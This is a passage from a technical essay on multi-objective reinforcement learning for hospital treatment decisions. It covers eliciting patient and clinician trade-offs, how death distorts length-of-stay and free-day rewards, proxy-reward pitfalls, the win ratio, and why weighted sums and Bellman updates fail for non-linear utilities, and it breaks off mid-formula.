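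Many intensive care patients can't state a preference, so someone else has to speak for them. In *Health values of the seriously ill*, relatives and other surrogates underestimated how much patients valued their present lives. Across 1,041 patient-surrogate pairs, the gap averaged the equivalent of about one month in a year.

Doctors' preferences also differ from patients', but not always in the same direction. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* covers a survey in which 70 per cent of physicians, but only 45 per cent of patients, chose 19 months of life with a 36 per cent risk of severe side effects over 9 months with a 15 per cent risk. In another survey it covers, 42 per cent of patients but only 18 per cent of physicians thought six months of chemotherapy worthwhile for one extra month. Similarly, *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* found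 that 44 per cent of patients and 17 per cent of health care providers accepted worse side effects to gain eight weeks. Perhaps doctors respond more strongly to the size of the benefit. Because the direction of the difference varies, no fixed correction would turn a doctor's weight into a patient's.

The treatment people receive may be an even weaker guide to what they want. Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization*, linked the stated preferences of 5,373 older Americans to their insurance records. In scenarios of severe pain or disability near death, 69 per cent would reject all life-prolonging treatment and 9.9 per cent would accept it in both scenarios. The groups did not differ in hospital admissions, intensive care visits, life-prolonging treatments or costs. Most respondents were not dying, so many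 had no occasion to act on their preferences. But even among those who later died, the researchers found no link between stated preferences and life-prolonging treatment. This is a problem for any method that infers patients' priorities from their treatment records.

### Asking for a weight, or showing where it matters

The direct method is to ask the patient or clinician for a weight. This assumes that they understand the scales of the objectives and have a settled trade-off to report, which careful thought doesn't necessarily produce. In the randomised trial *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, seriously ill inpatients encouraged to deliberate were as uncertain as those who answered intuitively. The intuitive choices also matched the patients' own ratings of health states at least as well as the deliberative choices did.

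In a discrete choice experiment, participants choose repeatedly between described situations, and a statistical model estimates their trade-offs from these choices, so they don't have to give numbers themselves. *Intensive care doctors and nurses personal preferences for Intensive Care* used this design with staff from 13 Australian units and varied the need for prolonged hospital treatment separately from disability and the risk of death. The method still assumes that one formula fits a person's choices. In *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, almost half of the participants preferred a very poor state of health to immediate death, but also preferred a shorter time in that state to a longer one. A constant reward per day can't represent both preferences, because a positive reward makes the longer time better and a negative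 reward makes immediate death better.

In Lizotte's alternative, inverse preference elicitation, the analyst computes the best treatment for every weight and then tells the patient for which range of trade-offs each treatment is best. In a schizophrenia example in *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy express the limit of such a range as seven points of symptom relief for one point of daily functioning. The patient only has to know which side of that limit she falls on, not her exact weight.

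*A theoretical decision model to help inform advance directive discussions* gives an example of such limits for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. It compares full treatment with a "do not intubate" order, which rules out a breathing tube. For hypothetical patients with mild disease, the order became the better choice once they would give up at least a year of life to avoid one month of complications from intubation. For those with severe disease, it was nearly always better, except for patients who would give up less than three weeks to avoid those complications or less than two months to avoid long-term institutional care. Many people could easily place themselves on such a scale. The method relies on correct outcome estimates, however, and is harder to put into words with more than two objectives. Set-valued policies return several acceptable treatments, which also spares the patient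 from stating a weight.

### Inferring the weights

Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, describe two methods that use patient questionnaires. Latent Utility Q-Learning (LUQ-Learning) treats a patient's weights as hidden quantities that her survey answers reflect imperfectly. It estimates the weights from the answers, uses them to combine several outcomes into one utility, and finds the best decision rule for each stage of treatment, starting with the last. Survival Augmented Patient Preference Q-Learning (SAPP-Q-Learning) deals with survival and quality of life, and allows for patients whose date of death is unknown because the study ended first. Templin and colleagues say LUQ-Learning has strong theoretical guarantees, but these don't help if the survey measures something other than how patients trade off outcomes. The method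 also needs surveys from the same patients whose treatments and outcomes are on record.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, infer the reward weights from a few demonstrations. They train policies for many sets of weights, then score each candidate set by how probable the demonstrated actions are under its policy, how well its value estimates fit the rewards and next states that followed, and how common similar weights were in the training data. They tested the method on standard multi-objective and safety tasks, none of them medical, and the resulting policies matched the preferences behind the demonstrations.

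The method assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally for her weights and that the training data include the weights behind each recorded action, which hospital records do not. Demonstrations also only narrow the weights to a range between switch points. In the earlier example with Fast, Middle and Slow, a doctor who always follows Middle could have any weight on survival from 0.43 to 0.75. This doesn't matter while the same three policies are the only options, but the estimate may fail if a new treatment creates a switch point inside that range.

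Clinical notes are another source. For *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, a language model read the discharge summaries of sepsis patients and graded each stay from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained a reward function so that stays with higher grades earned higher returns. They started from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that stay i is better than stay j is

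exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)],

where R is the total reward of a stay. A lead of 2 points, for example, gives a probability of 0.88. Pairs with a larger difference in grade, and summaries with more information about sepsis, counted for more in training.

On 150 summaries, the language model agreed with three clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. When doctors' treatment was closer to the learned policy, patients had more days without organ support, and the association with mortality was about as strong as for policies trained on survival. The paper presents both findings as associations. Less severe cases may be easier to treat as the policy recommends, although the analysis adjusted for several measures of severity.

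The grading scale also ranks any survival above any death, which is a value judgement. Grades 1 and 2 are for patients who died, and grade 3 is for survivors with severe unresolved complications. Most of the patients in the 2002 survey would have ranked some of these outcomes the other way round. Agreement between the model and the clinicians shows that both applied the scale in the same way, not that patients would accept it. The learned reward is again a single number with a fixed trade-off inside.

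The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent an expert's judgment that two outcomes are impossible to rank. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the expert answer "incomparable" and learn a separate reward for each objective from the answers, so the eventual user can choose the trade-off. They assume that the expert gives this answer because the objectives conflict, not because she is confused or lacks information. They also prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements has a convex training problem, so the algorithm may settle on a suboptimal solution.

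Some researchers use language models to simulate stakeholders instead of asking people. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested this for appointment scheduling and emergency department planning. When simulated staff rated the importance of waiting time, idle time and overtime, the ratings differed by role and changed with conditions in the clinic. Letting the simulated staff discuss their ratings could erase the differences between roles, while simple averaging preserved them. When simulated stakeholders chose between pairs of emergency department plans, their choices depended largely on the order in which the plans were presented. The study did not compare the ratings with those of real patients or staff, so even the stable ratings are not evidence of what people want.

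### PiPrO: a dial between patients and physicians

Most of these methods look for one person's weights or treat everyone's weights as the same. PiPrO is based on the observation that patients and physicians may want different things. Templin and colleagues cite an experiment that described cholesterol-lowering drugs by six attributes. Patients ranked the risk of liver damage first, how they had to take the drug second, and how often they had to take it third. Providers ranked how and how often the drug was taken last.

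PiPrO takes two numerical representations of the same case, one written from the community's viewpoint and one from the physician's. A small neural network turns each into a score, and the system blends them:

final score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score.

The system learns α, a number between 0 and 1, from both groups' feedback. It predicts an outcome, such as whether a patient will take her medication, and doesn't choose treatments.

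Templin and colleagues tested it on 10,000 simulated cases. They generated the community's feedback by randomly flipping some of the true outcomes. The physicians' feedback was available for only some cases and was biased towards predicting that patients would take their medication. α fell as the community's feedback became noisier and rose as the physicians' feedback became more biased. The learned α often moved close to 0 or 1, although predictions were most accurate when it was between about 0.4 and 0.6.

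In the simulation, both groups report on the same true outcome and disagree only because one makes random errors and the other is biased, so their values don't conflict. The learned α therefore measures which group's reports are more reliable. When a patient would accept a higher risk of death to go home and her doctor would not, neither is mistaken, and feedback on accuracy can't determine whose wish should count. The system also uses a single α for all cases, so it can't favour the patient in one decision and the physician in another.

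### Who may weigh a bed against a life?

Patients and hospitals both want short stays. About four in five of the frail older people above rated staying out of hospital as important, while hospitals want to free beds. The weight w doesn't distinguish between these reasons. A clinician who lowers w from 0.9 to 0.7 may be following the patient's wishes or overriding them, and the policy will recommend the same treatment either way.

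Opponents of considering hospital resources in treatment advice argue that a doctor acts for the individual patient. The patient bears the risk of an early discharge and hasn't agreed to bear it for others. A patient who suspected that the software was also designed to free beds would have reason to distrust everything it recommended. A penalty on bed days also falls most heavily on people who recover slowly, many of whom are old or disabled.

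The opposing argument is that the reward should also account for other patients. Someone who waits in the emergency department because the unit is full may die there, and a reward that ignores bed days gives that risk no weight. Doctors already make such decisions when units are crowded, usually without stating how they weigh one patient's needs against another's, and an explicit weight would at least let others inspect that trade-off. The argument is strong when the freed bed goes to a sicker patient, but much weaker when the shorter stay only saves money or the unit has beds to spare.

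As a compromise, hospitals could ration, but only by a published rule that an accountable body sets in advance and patients can appeal. Equal cases would then receive equal treatment, and clinicians would not have to weigh a patient's life against hospital capacity at the bedside. But rules are coarse and slow to change, while occupancy changes by the hour. The body would also have to state how many bed days it considers equivalent to one death, which committees may be reluctant to do in public.

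Clinicians and families can clash over prolonging a patient's life even when beds are plentiful. Fiester's *Surrogate Wars* describes a view among health professionals that death can be better for a patient than life with great suffering or severe cognitive loss. Nurses report distress when families insist that they continue aggressive treatment. A clinician who believes death is sometimes better might give survival a low weight out of concern for the patient, and a hospital short of beds would welcome the same weight because it could free beds.

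Designers can at least avoid mixing the two motives by giving the patient's burden and the hospital's bed use separate rewards. The patient or her surrogate can then set the weight on burden, and a public rule can set the weight on bed use. Someone who rejects bedside rationing can set the weight on bed use to zero and still use the rest of the system.

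## What happens when mortality and length of stay are added into one score?

Separate rewards help only if each one measures its own goal. A plain reward for a short stay does not, because death also ends a stay. Statisticians call death a *competing event* for discharge because a patient who dies can no longer be discharged. *Burden of Antimicrobial Resistance* points out that in studies of drug-resistant infections, a rapid death is the worst possible outcome but also shortens the stay.

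### When an early death outscores a survival

Suppose the survival objective scores 1 for a patient who lives and 0 for one who dies, and the stay objective scores 1 − days/30. A patient who dies on day 2 gets 0 for survival and 0.93 for stay. One who goes home after 14 days gets 1 and 0.53. Their weighted sums are

death: 0.93(1 − w)

survival: w + 0.53(1 − w).

The death scores higher than the survival when 0.4(1 − w) is greater than w, which is true for any w below 2/7, or about 0.29. At w = 0.2, for example, the death scores 0.75 and the survival 0.63.

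The problem remains when the objectives are kept separate. If ten patients in every hundred die on day 2 under one policy but would have gone home after 14 days under another, the first policy's average stay is 1.2 days shorter, although nobody goes home sooner. The first policy scores 0.10 lower on survival and 0.04 higher on stay, so the better policy does not dominate it, and both can lie on the Pareto front. A clinician who saw only the two averages might not realize that the deaths caused the shorter average stay.

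### Limits on the weights

An adjustable policy with this stay score therefore needs a lower limit on w. A death on day d outscores a survival with a stay of s days when w/(1 − w) is less than (s − d)/30. If the longest stay is D days, a lower limit of D/(D + 30) prevents this. The limit is 0.5 for stays of up to 30 days and 0.75 for stays of up to 90. Bansal and Sharma test weights from 0 to 1 in their intensive care benchmark. They set no lower limit and don't state how their stay reward scores a death.

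The limit only prevents a death from counting as an improvement in itself. The policy can still trade one patient's life for other patients' bed days. At w = 0.5, replacing the 14-day survival with the day-2 death lowers the total score by 0.3, and each day saved elsewhere raises it by 1/60. The total score therefore rises if the death saves other patients more than 18 days between them.

Past records can further limit which weights are acceptable. In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) train a policy for a proposed set of weights and reject the weights if the policy's estimated value is too far above or below the value of what clinicians did. They also reject the weights if the lower confidence bound on the policy's value is too far below the estimate, because the records then provide too little evidence about the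 policy. If the weights fail either test, the method searches for the nearest weights that pass. In a toy task with true weights of 0.5 and 0.5, a loose tolerance for departures from past behaviour admitted half of the candidate weights, while a strict one admitted only the true weights.

Prasad and colleagues apply the method to weaning patients from ventilators. The method would probably reject a weight that led to many early deaths, because the resulting policy would differ from normal care. But it tests whether a weight is close to past practice and can be evaluated, not whether the weight is defensible. A hospital would also need an ethical lower limit.

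### Changing how deaths count

Designers can also change the stay score, most simply by giving every death the worst possible value, 0 in the example. The death on day 2 then scores 0 on both objectives, and no weight can rank it above a survival. But survival now counts twice. Even at w = 0, the death of a patient who would have gone home after 14 days lowers the combined score as much as 16 extra days in hospital. At w = 0.5, it lowers the score as much as 46 extra days. A clinician who sets w to 0 to find the policy with the shortest stays will therefore get one that is also optimized to prevent deaths.

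Another fix is to measure length of stay only among survivors. This can make a dangerous policy look efficient, because patients who recover slowly drop out of the average when they die. For example, if one patient would go home after 6 days and another after 26, the average is 16 days, but it falls to 6 if the second patient dies.

Brock, Barnes and colleagues (2011), in *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay*, simulated trials of pneumonia treatment to compare ways of handling deaths. In one scenario, the treatment raised the daily rate of discharge by 15 per cent and the daily rate of death by 50 per cent. An analysis of survivors only found a significant difference in discharge in 95 per cent of the trials, compared with 26 per cent for an analysis that treated death as a competing event. When the treatment instead lowered the death rate by a third, the survivors-only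 analysis found a difference in 14 per cent of trials and the competing-event analysis in 77 per cent. The survivors-only analysis was therefore more likely to detect faster discharge when the treatment increased deaths than when it reduced them.

Brock and colleagues also object that a doctor can't use a survivors-only estimate at admission, because she doesn't know who will survive. They show that assigning the worst outcome to patients who die yields the same discharge probabilities as the competing-event analysis, but discards the times of death. They recommend estimating discharge and death side by side.

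Leaving deaths out of the stay reward also requires care with the scale. If a programmer gives patients who die a stay reward of 0, they get the worst score on the scale 1 − days/30 but the best score on the scale −days/30. On the second scale, the early death again scores higher than the 14-day survival, this time at any w below 7/22, or about 0.32.

### Free days

Clinical trials often combine mortality and length of stay into "free days". Hospital-free days are the days a patient spends alive and out of hospital within a fixed period, and ventilator-free days are the days alive without a breathing machine. A patient who dies usually scores 0. *Individualized treatment rule for early steroid use in hospitalized patients* uses hospital-free days over 28 days as the outcome for deciding which pneumonia patients should receive steroids.

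Free days use a fixed exchange rate between survival and time in hospital. If the period is H days and a death scores 0, a survivor who leaves within the period scores H minus the days spent in hospital. The score is therefore a weighted sum in which each survival is worth H days. If the length-of-stay term is −days/30 for survivors and 0 for deaths, this corresponds to w = H/(H + 30), which is 0.48 for a 28-day period and 0.75 for a 90-day period.

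| Outcome | 1 − days/30 | Same, deaths score 0 | Free days, 28-day period | Free days, 90-day period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies in hospital on day 2 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes home after 14 days | 0.53 | 0.53 | 14 | 76 |
| Goes home after 28 days | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 | 62 |

With a 28-day follow-up, the death of a patient who would have gone home after 14 days lowers the total score as much as one extra hospital day for each of 14 other patients. With a 90-day follow-up, it lowers the score as much as one extra day for each of 76. The longer follow-up therefore gives this death more than five times as much weight relative to a hospital day, perhaps without anyone intending it. Shackleton, Vollam and colleagues (2025) reviewed 110 trials in *Reporting of Hospital-Free Days As an Outcome Measure in Critical Care Trials* and found that 43 used 90 days and 31 used 28.

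The trials also scored deaths differently. Thirty-two scored them as 0, three as −1 and one as +1, and 16 credited patients with the days they spent alive and out of hospital before they died. More than half did not specify a rule. A score of 0 makes death equal to spending the whole period in hospital. Bruhn, Kattan and Cavalcanti (2024), in *Challenges and limitations of using ventilator-free days as an outcome*, list the equivalent tie among the main criticisms of ventilator-free days. To patients, relatives and clinicians, death is a very different outcome from a month on a ventilator.

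Scoring deaths as −1 breaks the tie. *Remote Monitoring Approaches to Reduce Readmissions After Infection and Sepsis* does this so that an early death never looks better than a long hospitalisation. This matters for methods that use only the order of the outcomes, but in an average over 90 days it raises the penalty for the 14-day patient's death only from 76 days to 77. Shackleton and colleagues add that −1 ignores the value many patients place on days at home before they die.

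A single number can also hide opposite effects. Serpa, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Alternative approaches to analyzing ventilator-free days, mortality and duration of ventilation*, simulated a treatment that lowers mortality from 20 to 15 per cent but lengthens survivors' average time on a ventilator from 5 to 6.5 days. Both groups average about 18.4 ventilator-free days, since 0.85 × 21.6 and 0.80 × 23.0 are almost equal. With 300 patients in each group, a standard t test detected a difference in 5 per cent of the simulated trials, no more often than expected by chance. A reinforcement learning algorithm trained on ventilator-free days would likewise rate the two treatments about equally, although one saves five more lives per hundred patients.

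Real trials show similar conflicts. In TEAM, a trial of early exercise for ventilated patients, both groups had a median of 21 ventilator-free days, but 28-day mortality was 16 per cent with early exercise and 11 per cent with usual care. Bruhn and colleagues also mention LaSRS, a trial of steroids for severe lung injury, whose results suggested shorter ventilation but higher mortality.

### Ranking outcomes instead of adding them

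The *win ratio* avoids having to decide how many days in hospital equal one death. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*. Researchers compare every patient in the treatment group with every patient in the control group. If one patient in a pair died earlier during the time both were followed, the other wins. The researchers compare the next outcome, such as time to hospitalisation, only if death doesn't decide the winner. The win ratio is the number of pairs the treatment wins divided by the number it loses.

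*Hierarchical composite outcomes in acute ischaemic stroke with large infarct* applies this to TENSION, a trial of surgical clot removal for severe strokes. It ranks time to death first, then disability, serious adverse events and quality of life. Among 16,000 pairs, patients who had clot removal as well as medical treatment won 9,666 and lost 6,018, a ratio of 1.61. Wins exceeded losses by 22.8 percentage points, 15.7 of them from survival.

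Ranking death first within each pair doesn't guarantee that the treatment with fewer deaths wins overall. Suppose 12 per cent of patients die under treatment A and everyone else goes home after 7 days, while 10 per cent die under treatment B and everyone else goes home after 8. Count pairs in which both patients die as ties. A wins 88 per cent of the pairs, mostly because its survivors leave a day earlier, and loses 10.8 per cent, so its win ratio is 8.1 despite the extra deaths. If a one-day difference in stay counts as a tie, the ratio drops to 0.81 and B wins, so the choice of tie margin now affects the balance between deaths and length of stay, as the choice of weight did.

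Pocock and colleagues recommend also reporting the difference between wins and losses, overall and for each outcome, which would expose this problem. They note that researchers have rarely used weighted composites, partly because it is hard to agree on weights.

A stricter method considers length of ventilation only if the treatment group has no more deaths than the control group. In the simulated conflict above, Serpa and colleagues found that a test of this kind had the highest power, 79 per cent. But it mostly detected the longer ventilation under the treatment that saved lives, so its high power is of little use for identifying the better treatment.

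Reinforcement learning also needs a score for each patient, but the win ratio compares pairs of patients. A designer could compare each patient with a fixed group of past patients and use the share of wins minus the share of losses as the final reward. The past patients' outcomes would then determine how much a death lowers the reward relative to a longer stay.

### Going home too soon

A hospital can also shorten stays by discharging patients before they are ready. Suppose a patient goes home on day 5 and dies there on day 20. If the records contain only deaths in hospital, she scores 1 for survival and 0.83 for stay, even if the scoring gives recorded deaths the worst stay score. She also appears to have 23 hospital-free days over a 28-day period. If the researchers know about her death, she has either 0 or 15, depending on whether they credit her time at home.

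During the COVID-19 pandemic, some hospitals discharged dying patients early so that they could receive palliative care in the community. *Clinical Features, Inpatient Trajectories and Frailty in Older Inpatients with COVID-19* therefore counted deaths within 14 days of discharge. A policy trained only on in-hospital deaths could learn from such patients that early discharge is safe.

Hospital-free days can reflect a premature discharge if the patient is readmitted, because the days of the second stay are subtracted from the total. But of the 110 trials reviewed by Shackleton and colleagues, only 34 stated that they included readmissions, and 18 stopped counting at the first discharge. The reviewers strongly recommend continuing to count after the first discharge. Even then, records from a single hospital may not include a readmission elsewhere.

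Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, argue for the opposite choice, at least for survival. They use death before discharge from intensive care as the outcome, because they think a program should be judged only on what it can control. They say that penalising it when a patient dies 60 days after leaving may teach it that stabilising and discharging patients is a bad strategy. But when a short stay also earns a reward, a 90-day survival reward is safer. Treatment in intensive care can affect survival for months, and a score that ignored later deaths would reward a premature discharge even if the patient died as a result. Late deaths do add noise, and the program may learn more slowly from the 90-day reward.

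### Frequent signals of a distant goal

A survival reward comes only once per stay, so designers often add *proxy rewards* based on frequent measurements, such as the SOFA score and lactate, that stand in for the final outcome. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, combines 90-day survival with a general severity score and the pressure the ventilator applies to the lungs.

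Proxy rewards speed up learning, but training can end up optimizing them instead of the goal. In a sepsis simulator, Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023), in *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, trained policies on survival plus proxies based on vital signs. They then measured the policies' return on survival alone, with +100 for a discharge and −100 for a death. Raising the proxies' weight from 0.1 to 1 reduced this return from 2 to −8, below the return from training without proxies.

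One type of proxy reward cannot change which policy is best. Let Φ(s) be any measure of how well a patient in state s is doing. *Potential-based shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. When these terms are discounted and summed over a stay, each Φ added at one step is subtracted at the next. If the designer sets Φ to 0 at the end of the stay, only −Φ of the first state remains, and no treatment can change that. Riachi and colleagues point out that the SOFA and lactate rewards in early sepsis systems do not have this form, so those systems could favour a policy that is worse for survival.

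This guarantee is only as good as the main reward. Xu and colleagues give it up because they don't think mortality alone defines good care. They have a language model write candidate reward functions, then select one partly by how well it correlates with a score for each patient's stay. That score combines survival with the share of time the SOFA score is close to its admission value. As printed, the formula uses the absolute difference, so a patient loses credit for substantial organ recovery, just as for deterioration.

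Proxies can also bring back the problem of early death, because an hourly penalty for illness stops when the patient dies. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, reward a ventilation policy each hour for keeping measurements such as blood oxygen within safe ranges. This reward is between 0 and 1, and they subtract 1 each hour so that the policy does not prolong ventilation to collect more of it. They also add an hourly reward proportional to ventilator-free days. This combination balanced their goals better than using a survival reward of ±100, which outweighed the safe-range reward. The correlation between a stay's Q-values and its safe-range rewards was 0.37 with ventilator-free days and 0.04 with the survival reward.

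A patient who dies on the ventilator has no ventilator-free days, so each hour scores between −1 and 0. If she dies after four hours, the shortest period in the data, her total cannot be lower than −4. Yousuf and colleagues estimate the average value of the clinicians' treatment at −8.83, so a death within four hours scores better than the average result. Applying the hourly penalty to each death for the rest of the 30 days would remove most of that advantage.

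Shirali and colleagues use the proxies only to discard treatments that look poor under many different weightings. They then train the policy on 90-day survival, leaving the proxies out of the final reward. A misleading proxy can still cause a good treatment to be discarded, but good proxy values can no longer offset a death in the reward.

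## Which trade-offs can no choice of weights produce?

Even when every objective measures what it should, a weighted sum can pass over a treatment that many patients would choose. Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, give an example with four treatments and two scores. Suppose the scores are symptom relief and freedom from side effects, both out of 10. Call the treatments Gentle (1, 9), Strong (9, 1), Moderate (4.9, 4.9) and Reserve (4.6, 4.6). Moderate dominates Reserve, but nothing dominates Moderate, so it is Pareto-optimal. If w is the weight on relief, the weighted sums are

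Gentle: 9 − 8w

Strong: 1 + 8w

Moderate: 4.9

Reserve: 4.6.

Gentle scores at least 5 whenever w is 0.5 or less, and Strong scores at least 5 whenever w is 0.5 or more, so one of them always beats Moderate. A patient who sets w to 0.5 because she wants a balance gets a tie between Gentle and Strong.

On a graph with one score on each axis, every point on the straight line from Gentle to Strong has scores that add up to 10. Moderate's scores add up to 9.8, so it lies just below the line, in a dent in the Pareto front. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them, and a weighted sum can select only points on the hull's edge. In the earlier example with Fast, Middle and Slow, some weights selected Middle because it lay above the line from Fast to Slow. If Middle's survival score were 0.44 instead of 0.6, it would still be Pareto-optimal, but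 no weights would select it.

Dornheim (2022) points out in *gTLO* that training can therefore miss balanced solutions. Even if Moderate were slightly better, at (5.1, 5.1), it would have the highest weighted total only for w between 0.4875 and 0.5125.

Lizotte and Laber argue that a system should offer doctors Gentle, Strong and Moderate and let them choose. They would prefer to keep Reserve too, because it is nearly as good as Moderate and might suit a patient who is allergic to Moderate. When they applied their approach to data from a schizophrenia trial, it gave doctors more treatments to choose from than weighted sums did.

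### A coin flip that beats the moderate treatment

The case against weighted sums assumes that a policy always gives the same treatment in the same state. A policy that may randomise can choose Gentle or Strong with equal probability. Its average outcome is then (5, 5), which dominates Moderate, so it is correct that no choice of weights selects Moderate.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this holds in general, although researchers had believed the opposite for more than a decade. A *stationary* policy chooses using only the patient's current state, and in each state it can assign probabilities to several treatments. In problems with finitely many states and treatments, discounted rewards and no fixed end, the value vectors of all stationary policies form a convex set. The front therefore has no dents, and every Pareto-optimal policy is best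 for some set of weights.

Every point on the line between two achievable value vectors is also achievable. One proof uses how often a policy gives each treatment in each state, with later occasions counting less. The policy's value vector is the sum of the reward vectors, each multiplied by its frequency. Suppose a third stationary policy chooses treatments in each state in proportion to the average of two policies' frequencies. Its own frequencies then equal those averages, so its value vector is the average of the other two. Unequal mixtures of the frequencies give the other points on the line in the same way.

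Lu and colleagues illustrate this using a problem with two states and two actions. From the first state, the four policies that never randomise have values of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (12.5, 2) and (10, 2.5). None of the four dominates another, but no choice of weights makes (10, 2.5) the best. A policy that randomises can reach (10, 4.5), which is better.

Later work uses this theorem to defend weighted sums. Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024) cite it as their reason for using weighted sums in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) say that the incomplete fronts found in practice come mainly from training methods that add the objectives together too early. They also write that weighted sums remain limited in environments with concave (dented) fronts. Under the theorem's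 conditions, this limitation can apply only to *deterministic* policies, which never randomise.

No choice of weights singles out a particular randomised policy. In the two-state example, a weight on the first objective below 1/6 selects (4, 8.5), a weight between 1/6 and 1/2 selects (6.5, 8), and a higher weight selects (12.5, 2). The trade-offs between these points are optimal only when the weight is exactly 1/6 or 1/2. At each of those weights a range of mixtures ties, so the algorithm returns an arbitrary one.

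Lu and colleagues solve this by adding a bonus to the reward, equal to a constant α times the entropy of the policy's choice, which measures how unpredictable the choice is. The best policy then changes smoothly with the weights, and on four simulated robot tasks their algorithm outperformed earlier ones based on weighted sums. In a clinic, however, the bonus would reward unpredictable treatment for its own sake. With w = 0.5 and α = 1, the best policy in the four-treatment example gives Gentle and Strong to 28 per cent of patients each, Moderate to 25 per cent and Reserve to 19 per cent, although Moderate is better than Reserve on both scores.

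### What the average hides

The coin flip averages (5, 5), but half the patients get almost no relief and the other half get severe side effects. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses clinical treatment as its example of a decision where flipping a coin may be inappropriate. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2024) say in *Divide and Conquer* that people often prefer deterministic policies because these policies are safer, easier to interpret and easier to hold someone accountable for. Clinical trials randomise patients largely because nobody knows yet which treatment is better. Here, however, the doctor knows what each treatment does and could give Moderate to a patient who wants a balance.

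To express that patient's preference, the system needs a *utility function* u, which turns an outcome vector into one number for how good she finds it. A weighted sum is a linear utility function. The product of the two scores is a non-linear one that favours balance, because a low score on either objective pulls the whole product down. A system can apply a utility function in two ways:

utility of the average outcome = u(E[G])

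average utility of outcomes = E[u(G)].

G is the vector of returns for one patient, and E means the average over patients. The literature calls these criteria scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR). They are equal for a weighted sum, because the averaging and adding can be done in either order, but they can differ greatly for the product. In the table, every patient on a treatment is assumed to get exactly the scores listed.

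| Option | Average outcome | Weighted sum at w = 0.5 | Product: utility of the average outcome | Product: average utility of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | (1, 9) | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Strong | (9, 1) | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Moderate | (4.9, 4.9) | 4.9 | 24.01 | 24.01 |
| Reserve | (4.6, 4.6) | 4.6 | 21.16 | 21.16 |
| Coin flip between Gentle and Strong | (5, 5) | 5 | 25 | 9 |

The coin flip is the best option when judged by the utility of the average outcome, but Moderate is clearly the best when judged by average utility, which is no higher for the coin flip than for either extreme. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, point out that a policy can even be optimal by the utility of the average and have an average utility of zero. For example, if half the patients score (10, 0) and half score (0, 10), the average is again (5, 5),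 with a product of 25, but the product for every patient is 0.

*Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) repeats a rule from the earlier literature for choosing between the criteria. The utility of the average suits a policy used many times, with returns that accumulate across uses. Average utility suits a policy used only a few times, or one whose returns don't accumulate. Patients are the standard example of the second case in both *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) and *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026). If a patient goes through a treatment once and the result is bad, other patients' better results don't compensate her. Yet according to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), most published algorithms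 use either a weighted sum or the utility of the average.

For bed use, the utility of the average is reasonable, since a hospital's bed days accumulate across patients. A system that serves both patient and hospital would therefore need both criteria. Mertens and colleagues argue that no existing method can combine them. Their example is a work schedule for three people who handle toxic substances, where harm can depend on the dose in a day, the total over a month or the long-run average. Optimising for each timescale alone gave different schedules, and considering all of them together gave another.

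Calculating average utility also requires more information than a value vector contains. Moderate's 4.9 for relief may itself be an average, with 49 per cent of patients scoring 10 and the rest 0. Suppose side-effect scores are distributed in the same way. If the same patients do well on both, the average product of the two scores is 49. If the scores are independent, it is about 24, and if no patient does well on both, it is 0. Survival is always all-or-nothing in this way, because a patient either lives or dies. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore extend Pareto-optimality from average returns to the whole distribution of returns in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. A hospital that wants to respect preferences for balance would have to estimate how outcomes combine in individual patients.

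### Why the Bellman update fails

Non-linear utilities also cause problems for Q-learning, because the Bellman update compares treatments only by their future rewards. This works with a weighted sum, where the rewards a patient has already collected add the same amount to every option.

Peng and colleagues show how this fails when utility is the product of two objectives. Suppose a patient has collected (0, 10) so far, and the doctor can choose between a future worth (1, 1) and one worth (10, 0). The products of these future values are 1 and 0, so the update selects (1, 1). But the patient's totals would be (1, 11) or (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so (10, 0) is the better choice. If another patient in the same state had collected (10, 0), the future worth (1, 1) would be better, so a rule that depends only on the current state cannot choose correctly for both patients.

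Their solution is to include the rewards collected so far, R, and the number of steps left, t, in the state. When no steps are left, the value is u(R). Before that,

V(s, R, t) = max E[ V(s′, R + γᵀ⁻ᵗ r(s, a), t − 1) ],

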